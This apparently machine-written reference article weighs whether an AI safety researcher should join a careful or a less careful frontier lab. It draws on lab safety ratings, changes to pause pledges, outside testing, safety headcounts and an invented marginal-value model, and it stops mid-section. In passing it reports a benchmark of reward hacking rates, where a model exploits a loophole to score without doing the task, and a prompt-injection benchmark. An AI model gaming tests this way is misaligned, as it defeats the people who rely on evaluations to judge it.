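# Choosing between more and less safety-conscious AI labs as a safety employee

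## The choice and the labs involved

Several companies are building the most advanced AI systems, and they employ people to keep those systems from causing serious harm. Some of these people took the job because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. The companies differ in how seriously their leaders treat this risk, and people who share this concern disagree about whether to join the most careful company or a less careful one with fewer safety staff.

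Suppose a researcher who works on detecting when language models mislead their users has offers from two labs. The first has more than a hundred safety staff, a computing budget for their experiments, and leaders who talk publicly about catastrophe. She would have good colleagues there, and somebody would probably read her results before the lab released its next model. But she would be roughly its 120th safety employee, and if she declined, the lab would hire someone nearly as good. The second lab builds models about as strong but has only six safety staff. She might run the only project of its kind there. She might also spend a year asking for computing time, see the lab release a model over her objections, and leave with nothing she is allowed to publish.

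### Frontier labs and their safety staff

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. In late 2026 the three main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI division). All three released new flagship models within ten days of each other in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and the Chinese company Alibaba launched one in the same period. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, are also frontier labs. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026, in Hindi) counted seven major Meta models among the 44 that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had released that year by 18 November. Euronews' *OpenAI, Meta and xAI unleash flurry of new AI models this week* (2026) reported new models from all three companies in a single week in July.

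A safety employee is someone at a lab whose job is to reduce serious harm from its AI systems. The work comes in several kinds:

- Alignment research tries to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend. When a model pursues other aims, researchers speak of misalignment.
- Testers look for dangerous capabilities before a release, for instance whether a model could help somebody break into computer networks or build a weapon.
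- Security staff protect the lab's systems, and above all the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model.
- Monitoring means watching what models do once people are using them, inside the company as well as outside.
- Policy staff write and apply the lab's own rules, such as a safety framework, the published document that states which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Some also do research on regulation or deal with governments.

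The line between safety work and other work is blurry. Joe Carlsmith, who led a research team at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). That job is partly alignment research and partly writing rules for a model.

Nobody outside the labs knows how many safety employees there are. The columnist Parmy Olson asked the labs in early 2026, and when they declined to tell her, she had Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Her article in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reported 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about one in thirty. It attributed 119 of them to Anthropic.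 The three labs that answered her called the estimates too low, and Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all its key teams. A search of public profiles will certainly miss people, but Glass.ai also counted some who don't belong, such as temporary fellows and people who look for bugs in return for a reward. The figures are too rough to rank the labs, but they show that safety staff are a small minority at all of them and that a first offer could realistically come from a lab with a hundred safety staff.

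Most jobs at a frontier lab fall outside the definition. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, sorts lab jobs by their main effect. Engineers who make models more powerful, and people in sales, marketing, fund-raising or product design, mostly help the company succeed and so bring more powerful AI closer. 80,000 Hours advises its readers to avoid such jobs unless they trust the company's leadership a great deal. It thinks that people in roles aimed at the risks themselves can reduce risk even where the company as a whole is making things worse. Without that premise, there would be little reason to consider the second offer.

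### What "laggard" can mean

People sometimes call a less safety-conscious lab a laggard. The word is ambiguous, because a lab can lag in safety, in capability or in both, and these cases call for different decisions.

Labs can be more or less careful, depending on how seriously they treat catastrophic risk, and leading or trailing, depending on the strength of their models. In the summer of 2024, 80,000 Hours counted Meta among the four leading companies and described it as the only one that had not expressed concern about catastrophic risk, which by that account made it a leading but less careful lab. A careful company could also have models a year behind the leaders', and a start-up with weak models and no safety staff would be both trailing and less careful.

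For a researcher with two offers, it matters a lot how capable a careless lab's models are. If the models are weak, the lab may not be able to cause a catastrophe at all, at least for now, so good safeguards there prevent little. People worry most about a careless lab with the strongest models in the world. Advice to "join a laggard" could refer to either kind of lab, so it is useful to ask which one is meant. Nearly everyone who argues for it means a less careful lab that is close to the frontier.

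The more careful of two labs may still not be careful enough. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his October 2026 post *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, found a marked difference between Anthropic's technical staff and people at other labs, and thought OpenAI's problems ran deeper. But he also judged that even Anthropic's staff badly underrate the difficulties.

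### The opposing positions

In late 2024 the alignment researcher Mark Xu argued, in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, that too many of his colleagues were choosing Anthropic over Google DeepMind. He granted that Anthropic had the stronger safety culture, meaning the habits, incentives and authority that decide whether a safety concern changes what the lab does. That was in fact part of his case. A strong safety culture makes Anthropic a more pleasant place for a safety researcher to work, so researchers will drift there for reasons that have little to do with where they would do the most good. (He had heard that many join Anthropic without considering DeepMind at all, though he said he had no first-hand evidence for it.)

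The rest of his case was about power. DeepMind had a lot of talent and owned many computers, so it might well end up with the smartest models, and safety researchers should want whoever has those to have a flourishing safety department. Anthropic rented its computers, and a supplier such as Amazon could one day decide to keep them for a rival project. Xu accepted that safety work at DeepMind involves more politics and bureaucracy. He thought this would be decisive only if a safety researcher's effect came mostly through her own research, which he found possible but not very plausible.

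If researchers are choosing the wrong labs, it is probably because comfort draws them too strongly to pleasant workplaces with a strong culture. But this doesn't show that they are choosing wrongly, because research might also go best in those workplaces, as some people who replied to Xu thought. Others replied that a small lab is easier to change than a large one.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, made a related argument about labs much worse than DeepMind. In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), he imagined a rushed and careless company where ten employees worry about misalignment but have little money or standing to act on it. He wrote that "ten is much better than zero," provided the ten are really thoughtful about it, and he wanted every major developer to have at least some staff like that.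 Several commenters doubted that ten ordinary safety researchers would get much done. One commenter exempted Anthropic from the argument because so many people there would already try to put reasonable safeguards in place that one more adds far less, though the lab may still be a good place for research that others can use.

As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours considers it much better to work for a company that acknowledges the risks you care about and has teams working on them than for one that doesn't. It is more guarded about working at a frontier lab at all, and sums up its view as "it's complicated". It thinks such a job is the best thing some people could do, but that other jobs at the same companies might be extremely harmful. It advises anyone who takes a job at a frontier lab to assess both the role and the company carefully and to be ready to leave. 80,000 Hours draws on three surveys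 of people it regards as experts, and says that much of the matter remains in dispute.

The organisation last updated this review substantially in August 2024, and its description of the labs is now dated. It reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and, to some extent, Google DeepMind had voiced concern about catastrophic risk and had teams working on it. It contrasted them with Meta, whose chief AI scientist was then Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of AI safety, and listed xAI only as a contender. Its staff have since become more critical of the three labs that met its standard. In the autumn of 2026 Rob Wiblin wrote in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that all three had just had serious scandals. The rule of thumb may well still hold, but a reader in late 2026 has to reassess which labs satisfy it.

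Even with the old picture, the rule doesn't contradict Xu. Xu was arguing about how to choose between Anthropic and DeepMind, which both more or less pass the test. The rule does conflict with Shlegeris, partly because the two sides answer different questions. Shlegeris was asking where the industry needs safety staff, while 80,000 Hours advises individual readers, most of whom aren't unusually good at getting things done among indifferent colleagues. Every careless lab could badly need ten people who are, even if most of those who consider going would do better elsewhere. But a rule written for general readers doesn't much help someone who suspects she should be one of the ten.

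Some people advise against joining any of these labs, including Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. Douglas (2026) argues in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* that people concerned about AI safety put too much into cooperating with the labs and too little into public pressure. The choice between labs is for people who have heard that advice and decided to join one anyway.

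### Four ways to have an effect

A safety employee can most directly reduce the risk from a lab by working on its safeguards, which means testing and monitoring its models and helping to secure them. How much this helps depends on whether someone else would have done the work and whether the rest of the company keeps the safeguards in place. Shlegeris's argument is mostly about safeguards, because they are most likely to be missing at a careless lab.

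Research can benefit more than one lab, since others may adopt the results. A well-supported safety team has an obvious advantage in doing it. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers inside a frontier company may have stronger models, more computing power, better experimental tools and better collaborators than outsiders do. A less careful lab has some of these too, but its safety staff may get little access to them, and its managers may not let them publish. If they do publish, where they did the work matters much less.

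Safety employees can also influence a lab's decisions, by means ranging from a word with a manager to a public resignation. 80,000 Hours treats the hope of changing a company's culture as a bonus, and a poor main reason for taking a job there. Writers in 2026 have been more hopeful. Wiblin thinks that pressure on the labs, including from their own staff, has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort so far, partly because the companies fear that employees will conclude they work for the bad guys. In November 2026 Scott Alexander went further in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, urging employees to organise because skilled AI researchers are so scarce that a company would have to negotiate if a dozen top ones threatened to walk out. Both kinds of pressure work best where many colleagues share the concern, so they are likely to be weaker at the lab with six safety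 staff.

The last is a side effect on the race between labs. Good safety work can improve a lab's products and so strengthen the lab. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. It began as a way to control models, and it has arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance.

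Whether strengthening a lab is bad depends on the lab. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* includes the possibility that it is good, if the lab will handle very powerful AI responsibly or make the industry's practices safer. Someone who believes this of Anthropic can count it as a reason to take the first offer. Hardly anyone would believe it of a lab they consider careless, so strengthening that lab is a reason not to join, and the safeguards she builds there would have to do more good than strengthening the lab does harm. Labs also compete for the same researchers, chips and investors, so she may slow the less careful lab a little by joining its rival instead.

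## How to tell which lab takes safety more seriously

All four effects depend on which lab is more careful. This was given in the made-up example, but a real applicant has to work it out from outside, mostly from documents the labs wrote about themselves. Several organisations rate the labs, and their ratings are a reasonable place to start.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it published the fourth edition of the index in July 2026. It assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

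- risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous capabilities;
- current harms;
- safety frameworks;
- existential safety, which means plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities;
- governance and accountability;
- information sharing.

The institute's staff gathered public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then graded each company from A to F in the domains they knew about. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades into an overall score, where an A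 is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Lab | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
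| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Someone worried about extinction will care most about the existential safety grades, and the highest was a D+. The reviewers found that even the three leading labs had "no explicit safety strategy". Those labs scored higher than the rest because of their research record and their support for outside researchers.

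Some of the changes since the previous edition mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score is 0.02 points short of a C+, and the institute refers to it as a C+ in one place. If five reviewers grade a domain and one gives a B instead of a C, the company's overall score rises by about 0.03. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed.

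The gaps between groups are too large to explain that way. Three labs score above 2, Meta scores well below them, and the other five score below 1. An applicant choosing between Anthropic and xAI gets a clear answer from the index. Mark Xu's choice between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is closer. The two score the same on risk assessment, and Anthropic scores higher in the other five domains, with the widest gap in governance.

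The low scores for xAI and the Chinese companies need some care to interpret. For the first time since the index began, xAI didn't return the survey, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators, though the reviewers had plenty of other complaints about xAI. Chinese companies mostly follow binding rules and state standards, and make fewer of the voluntary commitments that American labs publish. The institute therefore gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, but a company with no published framework still scores badly.

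### Other ratings

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only the labs' published safety frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes how SaferAI scored 65 criteria, from 0% if a framework didn't mention the principle to 100% for exemplary practice. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than "weak". Surprisingly, Google DeepMind scored below Meta. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, explained that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. A lab with excellent safety researchers can therefore still get a low score.

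SaferAI still maintains its ratings and last updated them in July 2026. 80,000 Hours recommends AI Lab Watch, a site by Zach Stein-Perlman that compares the labs' public behaviour on safety, to people considering a lab job. But when the new index came out, neither AI Lab Watch nor Stein-Perlman's other site, AI Safety Claims, had been updated since September 2025.

Anthropic tends to come first in these ratings and OpenAI second, but the agreement is weaker evidence because the ratings aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute took its safety framework indicators and much of the evidence on them from SaferAI, and it used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for the existential safety domain. Its reviewers did their own scoring, but partly from the same material.

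A newer tracker tests the models rather than reviewing the labs' documents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on the first results from Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI security. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models had the best results on a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Google DeepMind can therefore look like the best or the worst of the major labs, depending on the test and the model. A lab whose models behave well can also still ignore its safety staff.

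### Whether anyone inside can stop a release

These ratings are worst at measuring safety culture, which is what an applicant most needs to know about. The Future of Life Institute admits that its focus on documented practices may undervalue culture. The institute also can't verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that their official reports are true. When a lab discloses little, the reviewers often can't tell whether its safeguards are poor or it just doesn't talk about them.

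Companies' assessments of themselves help little, because a framework that demands less is easier to implement fully and a candid company will rate itself lower. In the survey, the institute asked companies how far they had implemented their own safety frameworks. Google DeepMind answered fully, Anthropic and Meta substantially, and OpenAI that the work was in progress. These answers put Google DeepMind ahead of Anthropic, the reverse of the reviewers' ranking.

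The reviewers' comments on authority are more useful to a future employee than the grades:

- At OpenAI, leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks.
- At Google DeepMind, it's unclear which internal body could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes.
- Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions.
- xAI's framework doesn't name anyone who decides.
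- Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and the reviewers counted this in its favour as part of a system of accountability.

All of this concerns formal power. An officer with the authority to stop a release may never use it, while a respected engineer without that authority might get a launch postponed by talking to the right person. To judge safety culture directly, you'd want to know how often staff concerns changed what the lab did, which none of these ratings record.

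The closest measure in the index is how labs treat whistleblowers. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match what their policies promise. They had no incidents to assess at some of the lowest-ranked companies, which could mean that staff there are content or that they're afraid to complain.

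An applicant can ask current and former employees when a safety objection last delayed a launch and who made the decision. 80,000 Hours warns that current employees are selected for believing in the company, so their answers will be skewed even when they're honest. Former employees are probably a better source, but some have signed agreements not to criticise the company (OpenAI used money to get departing employees to sign these until May 2024), and many still own shares in it.

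### Evidence that costs the lab something

For the same reason, 80,000 Hours advises looking past company statements to large expenditures, corporate deals and other costly commitments, which are harder to fake. They're also harder to find, and none of the index's 37 indicators measures how much money or computing power a lab gives its own safety teams.

Announced figures don't show how much computing time an applicant would get. OpenAI once publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of very powerful AI, and the team reportedly never got it. In its survey answers, the company cites an initial commitment of $25 billion by the OpenAI Foundation, its non-profit arm, to curing disease and "AI resilience". In March 2026 the Foundation committed to invest at least the first billion within a year. Some of the money will pay for outside testing and safety research,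 but OpenAI didn't say how it would be divided between the two causes.

A delayed or restricted release is better evidence because it costs a lab revenue. Anthropic kept Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, from the general public, and released a successor with safeguards in June 2026. But any large company would probably hesitate to sell a tool that breaks into every major operating system. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it had made the model too flattering, but a year earlier it had reportedly allowed less than a week to test the original, according to the wiki page *Lab Safety Culture*. The same page says xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the safety report that leading labs usually publish with a major model. xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities but didn't publish the results.

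The clearest case of a lab losing money to keep a promise is Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model. Anthropic refused because of its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost a valuable contract. The index's reviewers still criticised Anthropic's military work, and cited a reported link to an air strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system there. He also said the use hadn't crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision. So even when Anthropic holds to its limits, it can't always see what its customers do within them.

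### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Most people who rank Anthropic first point to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it introduced in 2023. 80,000 Hours thought the policy had prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks within a year. The policy's most demanding part was a pledge to pause development if the safeguards weren't adequate.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on what Anthropic calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. It also provides for outside reviews of the Risk Reports and third-party checks on whether the company follows its own procedures.

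Anthropic argues that if a careful lab stops while a rival is close behind, the rival takes the lead, and a few months later the world gets the same dangerous model from people who worry about it less. The careful lab would also lose its access to the strongest models for research and much of its influence on the industry. A few months after making this argument, Anthropic endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, which is consistent with it. The Future of Life Institute points out that the endorsement applies only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. OpenAI attached similar conditions to its call for restraint.

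Critics argue that if every lab may relax its standards when its competitors do, each can justify doing so by pointing to another, and all of them drift down to the level of the least careful. One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board," and the institute asked the company to reverse it. Axios concluded in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the labs' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

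The worry about a ratchet seems right to me as far as the incentives go, but it's unfair to say Anthropic started it.

The January 2026 version of *Lab Safety Culture*, written before the change, already listed Google DeepMind as willing to implement some of its policies only if other labs did the same. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Counting broken pledges also makes the labs that promised least look better, since a company that never pledged to pause can't break that pledge.

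The reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework a B-, the best grade in the index, but the change matters more to a safety employee than that grade suggests. Under the old policy, a researcher who found that the safeguards weren't ready could point to a written rule requiring the company to stop. Now she has to win an argument about how close the competition is, and the people who judge that have a commercial interest in the answer.

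How much she has lost depends on whether Anthropic's leaders would have kept the old pledge, which nobody can now test. If they would have rewritten it as soon as it hurt the company, then dropping it early did little harm and made the policy more honest. There is some evidence for this, since Anthropic had already weakened the policy once, shortly before it released Claude 4 in 2025. But if they would have kept it, the company gave up the strongest check its staff could have used against management.

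### What outside evaluators get to see

Outside evaluators can check some of what a lab claims, so it matters how much they see and what they may publish. OpenAI said in its survey answers that it gave some testers a version of the model before release without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. It also let testers who needed it read the model's written reasoning. It named METR and the American and British government institutes as testers with no financial ties to it, apart from free credits for running the tests.

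The outside testing had limits. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish their findings before a release, and OpenAI has the final say on the content of its system cards. OpenAI also said that these tests finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company, which is too late to catch a problem that arises there. METR did publish its own report after OpenAI reviewed and redacted it, and said the review had not changed the report's "conclusions, takeaways or tone". That is reassuring about the redactions, although readers have to take METR's word for it.

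OpenAI had the strongest record on outside testing of the three labs in the first half of 2026. Anthropic did worse on outside testing than its overall rank would suggest. The reviewers praised its own tests for scheming and misalignment but noted that it had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Google DeepMind gave its outside testers a model with the relevant filters switched off. It pays them, says the payment never depends on their conclusions, and publishes its own summary of what they found.

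In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. An evaluator working inside a lab could learn things that tests of a finished model would not reveal, such as how the lab handled a warning. The value of the promise depends on which systems and conversations stay closed to evaluators, and whether they can publish without the lab's consent. An applicant should ask both companies about these limits.

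### Who does the rating

The people who judge the labs often have ties to them or strong views about them. 80,000 Hours discloses one example in a note to its review, which recommends an article by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies can do to reduce risk. Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is 80,000 Hours' largest funder. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who used to work at OpenAI and owns equity in both companies. Carlsmith moved from Coefficient Giving to Anthropic. Stein-Perlman gave feedback on the review, which recommends his AI Lab Watch.

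Other raters have connections as well:

- Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, chaired OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as of early 2026, and an OpenAI model did best on his company's test of reward hacking. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model did worst on prompt injection.
- The index uses benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, was a safety adviser to xAI in 2025. xAI got an F in that domain anyway.
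- METR's staff now include Benton, who came from Anthropic.

The Future of Life Institute has a different kind of stake, because it campaigns for AI regulation. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign in February 2026, and its index grades companies partly on their stance towards regulation and on whether they endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. One of its reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, an organisation that lobbies for such rules. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and campaigning isn't the same as owning shares. Still, reviewers like these will probably grade every lab harshly, especially those that fight regulation.

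Ties through marriage, funding and past employment are more likely to favour a particular company, and among people who worry about catastrophic risk that company is usually Anthropic. These ties don't show that Anthropic's first place is wrong. The index's reviewers ranked it first but also criticised it scathingly in the same document. But a recommendation from a friend in this community is weaker evidence than it feels, because the friend may well know people at Anthropic and nobody at Google DeepMind.

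### How long a ranking lasts

Labs can change a lot in the three or four years a safety employee might stay at one. When 80,000 Hours revised its review in August 2024, AI Lab Watch ranked Anthropic first, then OpenAI, then Google DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. The newest index has the same top three in the same order, so anyone who chose among them by rank would have been right for at least two years.

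The lower ranks of the index have changed. Meta received a failing grade in the first edition, in late 2024, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By July 2026 it was fourth. It had published a more detailed safety framework, and the reviewers thought it was starting to engage with risks it used to dismiss. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in about seven months.

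The order of the top labs has stayed stable, but what they are willing to promise has changed. 80,000 Hours predicted in 2024 that commercial pressure would make the companies behave more alike, and it has done so on pausing. Someone who joined Anthropic that year because it had pledged to stop if necessary now works for a company that, like its main rivals, makes stopping depend on what others do. The index's evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, before the scandals at all three leading labs that Wiblin wrote about in the autumn.

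Meta's rise shows that a less careful lab's standing can improve within the length of one job, which may encourage applicants considering such a lab. But it's weak evidence that safety staff can cause such a change, because the reviewers dated the shift in Meta's attitude to a change in its leadership.

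## What one more safety employee adds

An applicant who knows which lab is more careful still doesn't know where she would do more good. That depends on how much would change if she took the job, which economists call her marginal value. It can be far below the average contribution of existing staff. Suppose a lab hires its first tester, who finds within a week that the new model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. A second tester finds subtler problems that the first had no time to look for. Fifty testers would spend much of the day rechecking each other's findings. Dismissing the whole team would be reckless, but a fifty-first tester would change very little.

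Most arguments for joining a lab with few safety staff assume that each added person contributes less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. Shlegeris relied on this assumption in the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, where he wrote that he usually advises safety staff not to quit a company that has very few of them, though his advice depends on their skills.

Her marginal value also depends on who would get the job if she turned it down. If a lab has a fixed number of posts and the next candidate is nine-tenths as good, hiring her adds only a tenth of her value to that lab. If that candidate takes a safety job elsewhere instead, the field still gains one safety employee, though not at the lab she chose. A less careful lab is more likely to leave the post empty, so she is less likely to displace someone there. The calculation below leaves out replacement and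 counts her as a full addition at either lab.

### A simple model

The following model is an illustration made for this reference. It has no published source, and all the inputs are invented.

value = p × r × [g(n + 1) − g(n)]

- p is the chance that this lab's systems are the ones that matter, which depends mostly on how close the lab is to the frontier.
- r is the share of the lab's risk that safety staff could remove between them, given how receptive the leaders are.
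- n is the number of safety staff the lab already has.
- g(n) is the part of that removable share that n people achieve. The model uses g(n) = n/(n + k).

The constant k sets how quickly returns diminish. It is the number of safety staff at which a lab gets half of what such staff could ever achieve there. With k = 50, five people achieve 9% of that maximum, fifty achieve half and two hundred achieve 80%. Adding one person to a team of n adds k/[(n + k)(n + k + 1)] of the maximum, so in a large team the value of one more person is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the team's size.

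At a careful lab with p = 0.3, r = 0.5 and 200 safety staff, a 201st adds 50/(250 × 251), or about 0.0008, to g. Multiplying by p and r gives about 0.00012. At a less careful lab with p = 0.1, r = 0.1 and five safety staff, a sixth adds 50/(55 × 56), or about 0.016, and multiplying by p and r gives about 0.00016. A new employee therefore does about a third more good at the less careful lab, although its systems are less likely to matter and its leaders mostly don't listen. The product of p and r is 15 times higher at the careful lab, but the sixth person adds about 20 times as much to g as the 201st.

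This is a narrow win, and it reverses once r at the less careful lab falls below about 0.074. No applicant can tell from outside whether safety staff could remove 10% of a lab's risk or 7%. Other changes to the inputs can also reverse it:

| Change to the example | Careful lab | Less careful lab |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00012 | 0.00016 |
| r = 0.05 at the less careful lab | 0.00012 | 0.00008 |
| p = 0.3 at both labs | 0.00012 | 0.00049 |
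| k = 20 at both labs | 0.00006 | 0.00031 |
| k = 100 at both labs | 0.00017 | 0.00009 |

Nobody has measured k, and the careful lab is the better choice once k passes about 62. Still, the comparison depends mostly on receptiveness, r. An applicant can make a rough guess at n by counting people and at p by comparing models, but r could plausibly be anything from zero to a third. The case of Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, might show what zero looks like. He alleges that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that the company was failing to prioritise safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, ahead of a planned presentation to its leaders on safety problems. So far these are only his claims in a lawsuit, which Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported in June.

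The inputs n and r are also connected. A lab usually has only five safety staff because its leaders don't want more, and such leaders are unlikely to act on what the five tell them. So a low n, which favours the less careful lab, is also evidence of a low r. Someone who picks a lab purely for its small safety team will tend to pick one where safety staff achieve little. A better prospect would be a lab whose safety team is small for some other reason, perhaps because the lab is new or because its leaders have only recently come to want more safety staff.

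Because the value of working at the less careful lab rises in proportion to r, only the average of r matters, which makes uncertainty about r a weaker objection than it may seem. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the leaders will ignore her almost completely (r = 0.01) and a 30% chance that they turn out to be fairly open (r = 0.3). The average is 0.097, which is above the threshold, so the less careful lab still comes out ahead, even though she will probably achieve almost nothing there. Some people would find such a job unbearable, and they can reasonably count that against it.

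### How many safety staff the labs have

Real values of n are hard to find. The widest count is still Glass.ai's 373 people at four labs, which Olson (2026) published on 18 March in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. Anthropic has 119 of them, which leaves 254 for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI together. A summary circulating online puts about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but neither number is in the column, and the summary gives no source for the OpenAI figure. If that figure were right, Google DeepMind would have only about fifty.

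In early 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in the Washington Post article *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to two people who spoke to the newspaper. The article contrasted this with the dozens doing similar work at OpenAI and other rivals. xAI gave the Future of Life Institute similar numbers in mid-2025, reporting three people on a team that did both research and jailbreak prevention, and one more in product safety. It began recruiting for safety posts in early 2026, after Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. In July the Future of Life Institute still saw "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there.

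Most other labs don't give numbers. The Future of Life Institute's survey asks each company roughly how many full-time technical staff its safety teams have. OpenAI and Anthropic answered with the names of teams, and so did Meta when it took part in 2026. Z.ai reported 20 to 30 people in late 2025, across teams for evaluation, safety and post-training (the stage that shapes a trained model's behaviour). Half a year later it reported "10+" in a single safety centre that works on immediate product safety. The company may have cut its safety staff, or it may have left two teams out of the count.

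The outside counts differ even more because they cover different kinds of work. Glass.ai included people who work on security or on keeping chatbots from harming users' mental health, as well as people who study whether models share human aims. It also checked staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff". *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted only technical safety researchers and found 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and about 600 in the whole field, inside and outside the labs.

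For most applicants, the relevant count is how many people at a lab work on their problem or something close to it, not how many work on safety in total. If a lab has forty people guarding its network, that doesn't reduce the value of adding someone who studies deception in language models. A lab with 119 safety staff might have four people working on deception or something similar, and her marginal value could then be as high there as at a much smaller lab.

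Even with the wide count, real numbers can change the answer. The researcher with two offers would be the 120th safety employee at one lab and the seventh at the other. If p, r and k stay as they were, the careful lab is now the better choice, at 0.00026 against 0.00016. The other lab would need an r of about 0.17 to match it, which would mean its leaders listened a good deal more than those in the first example. But Anthropic considers 119 too low. If a lab like it had more than about 170 safety employees, the less careful lab would be the better choice again. She would have to ask for that number in an interview, since the company hasn't published it.

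### Weak links and layers

The function g treats safety staff as interchangeable, but in practice they do different jobs, and the value of one more person depends on how those jobs fit together. One reader, replying to *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, thought the choice between labs depended on whether safety work follows an O-ring or a Swiss cheese pattern.

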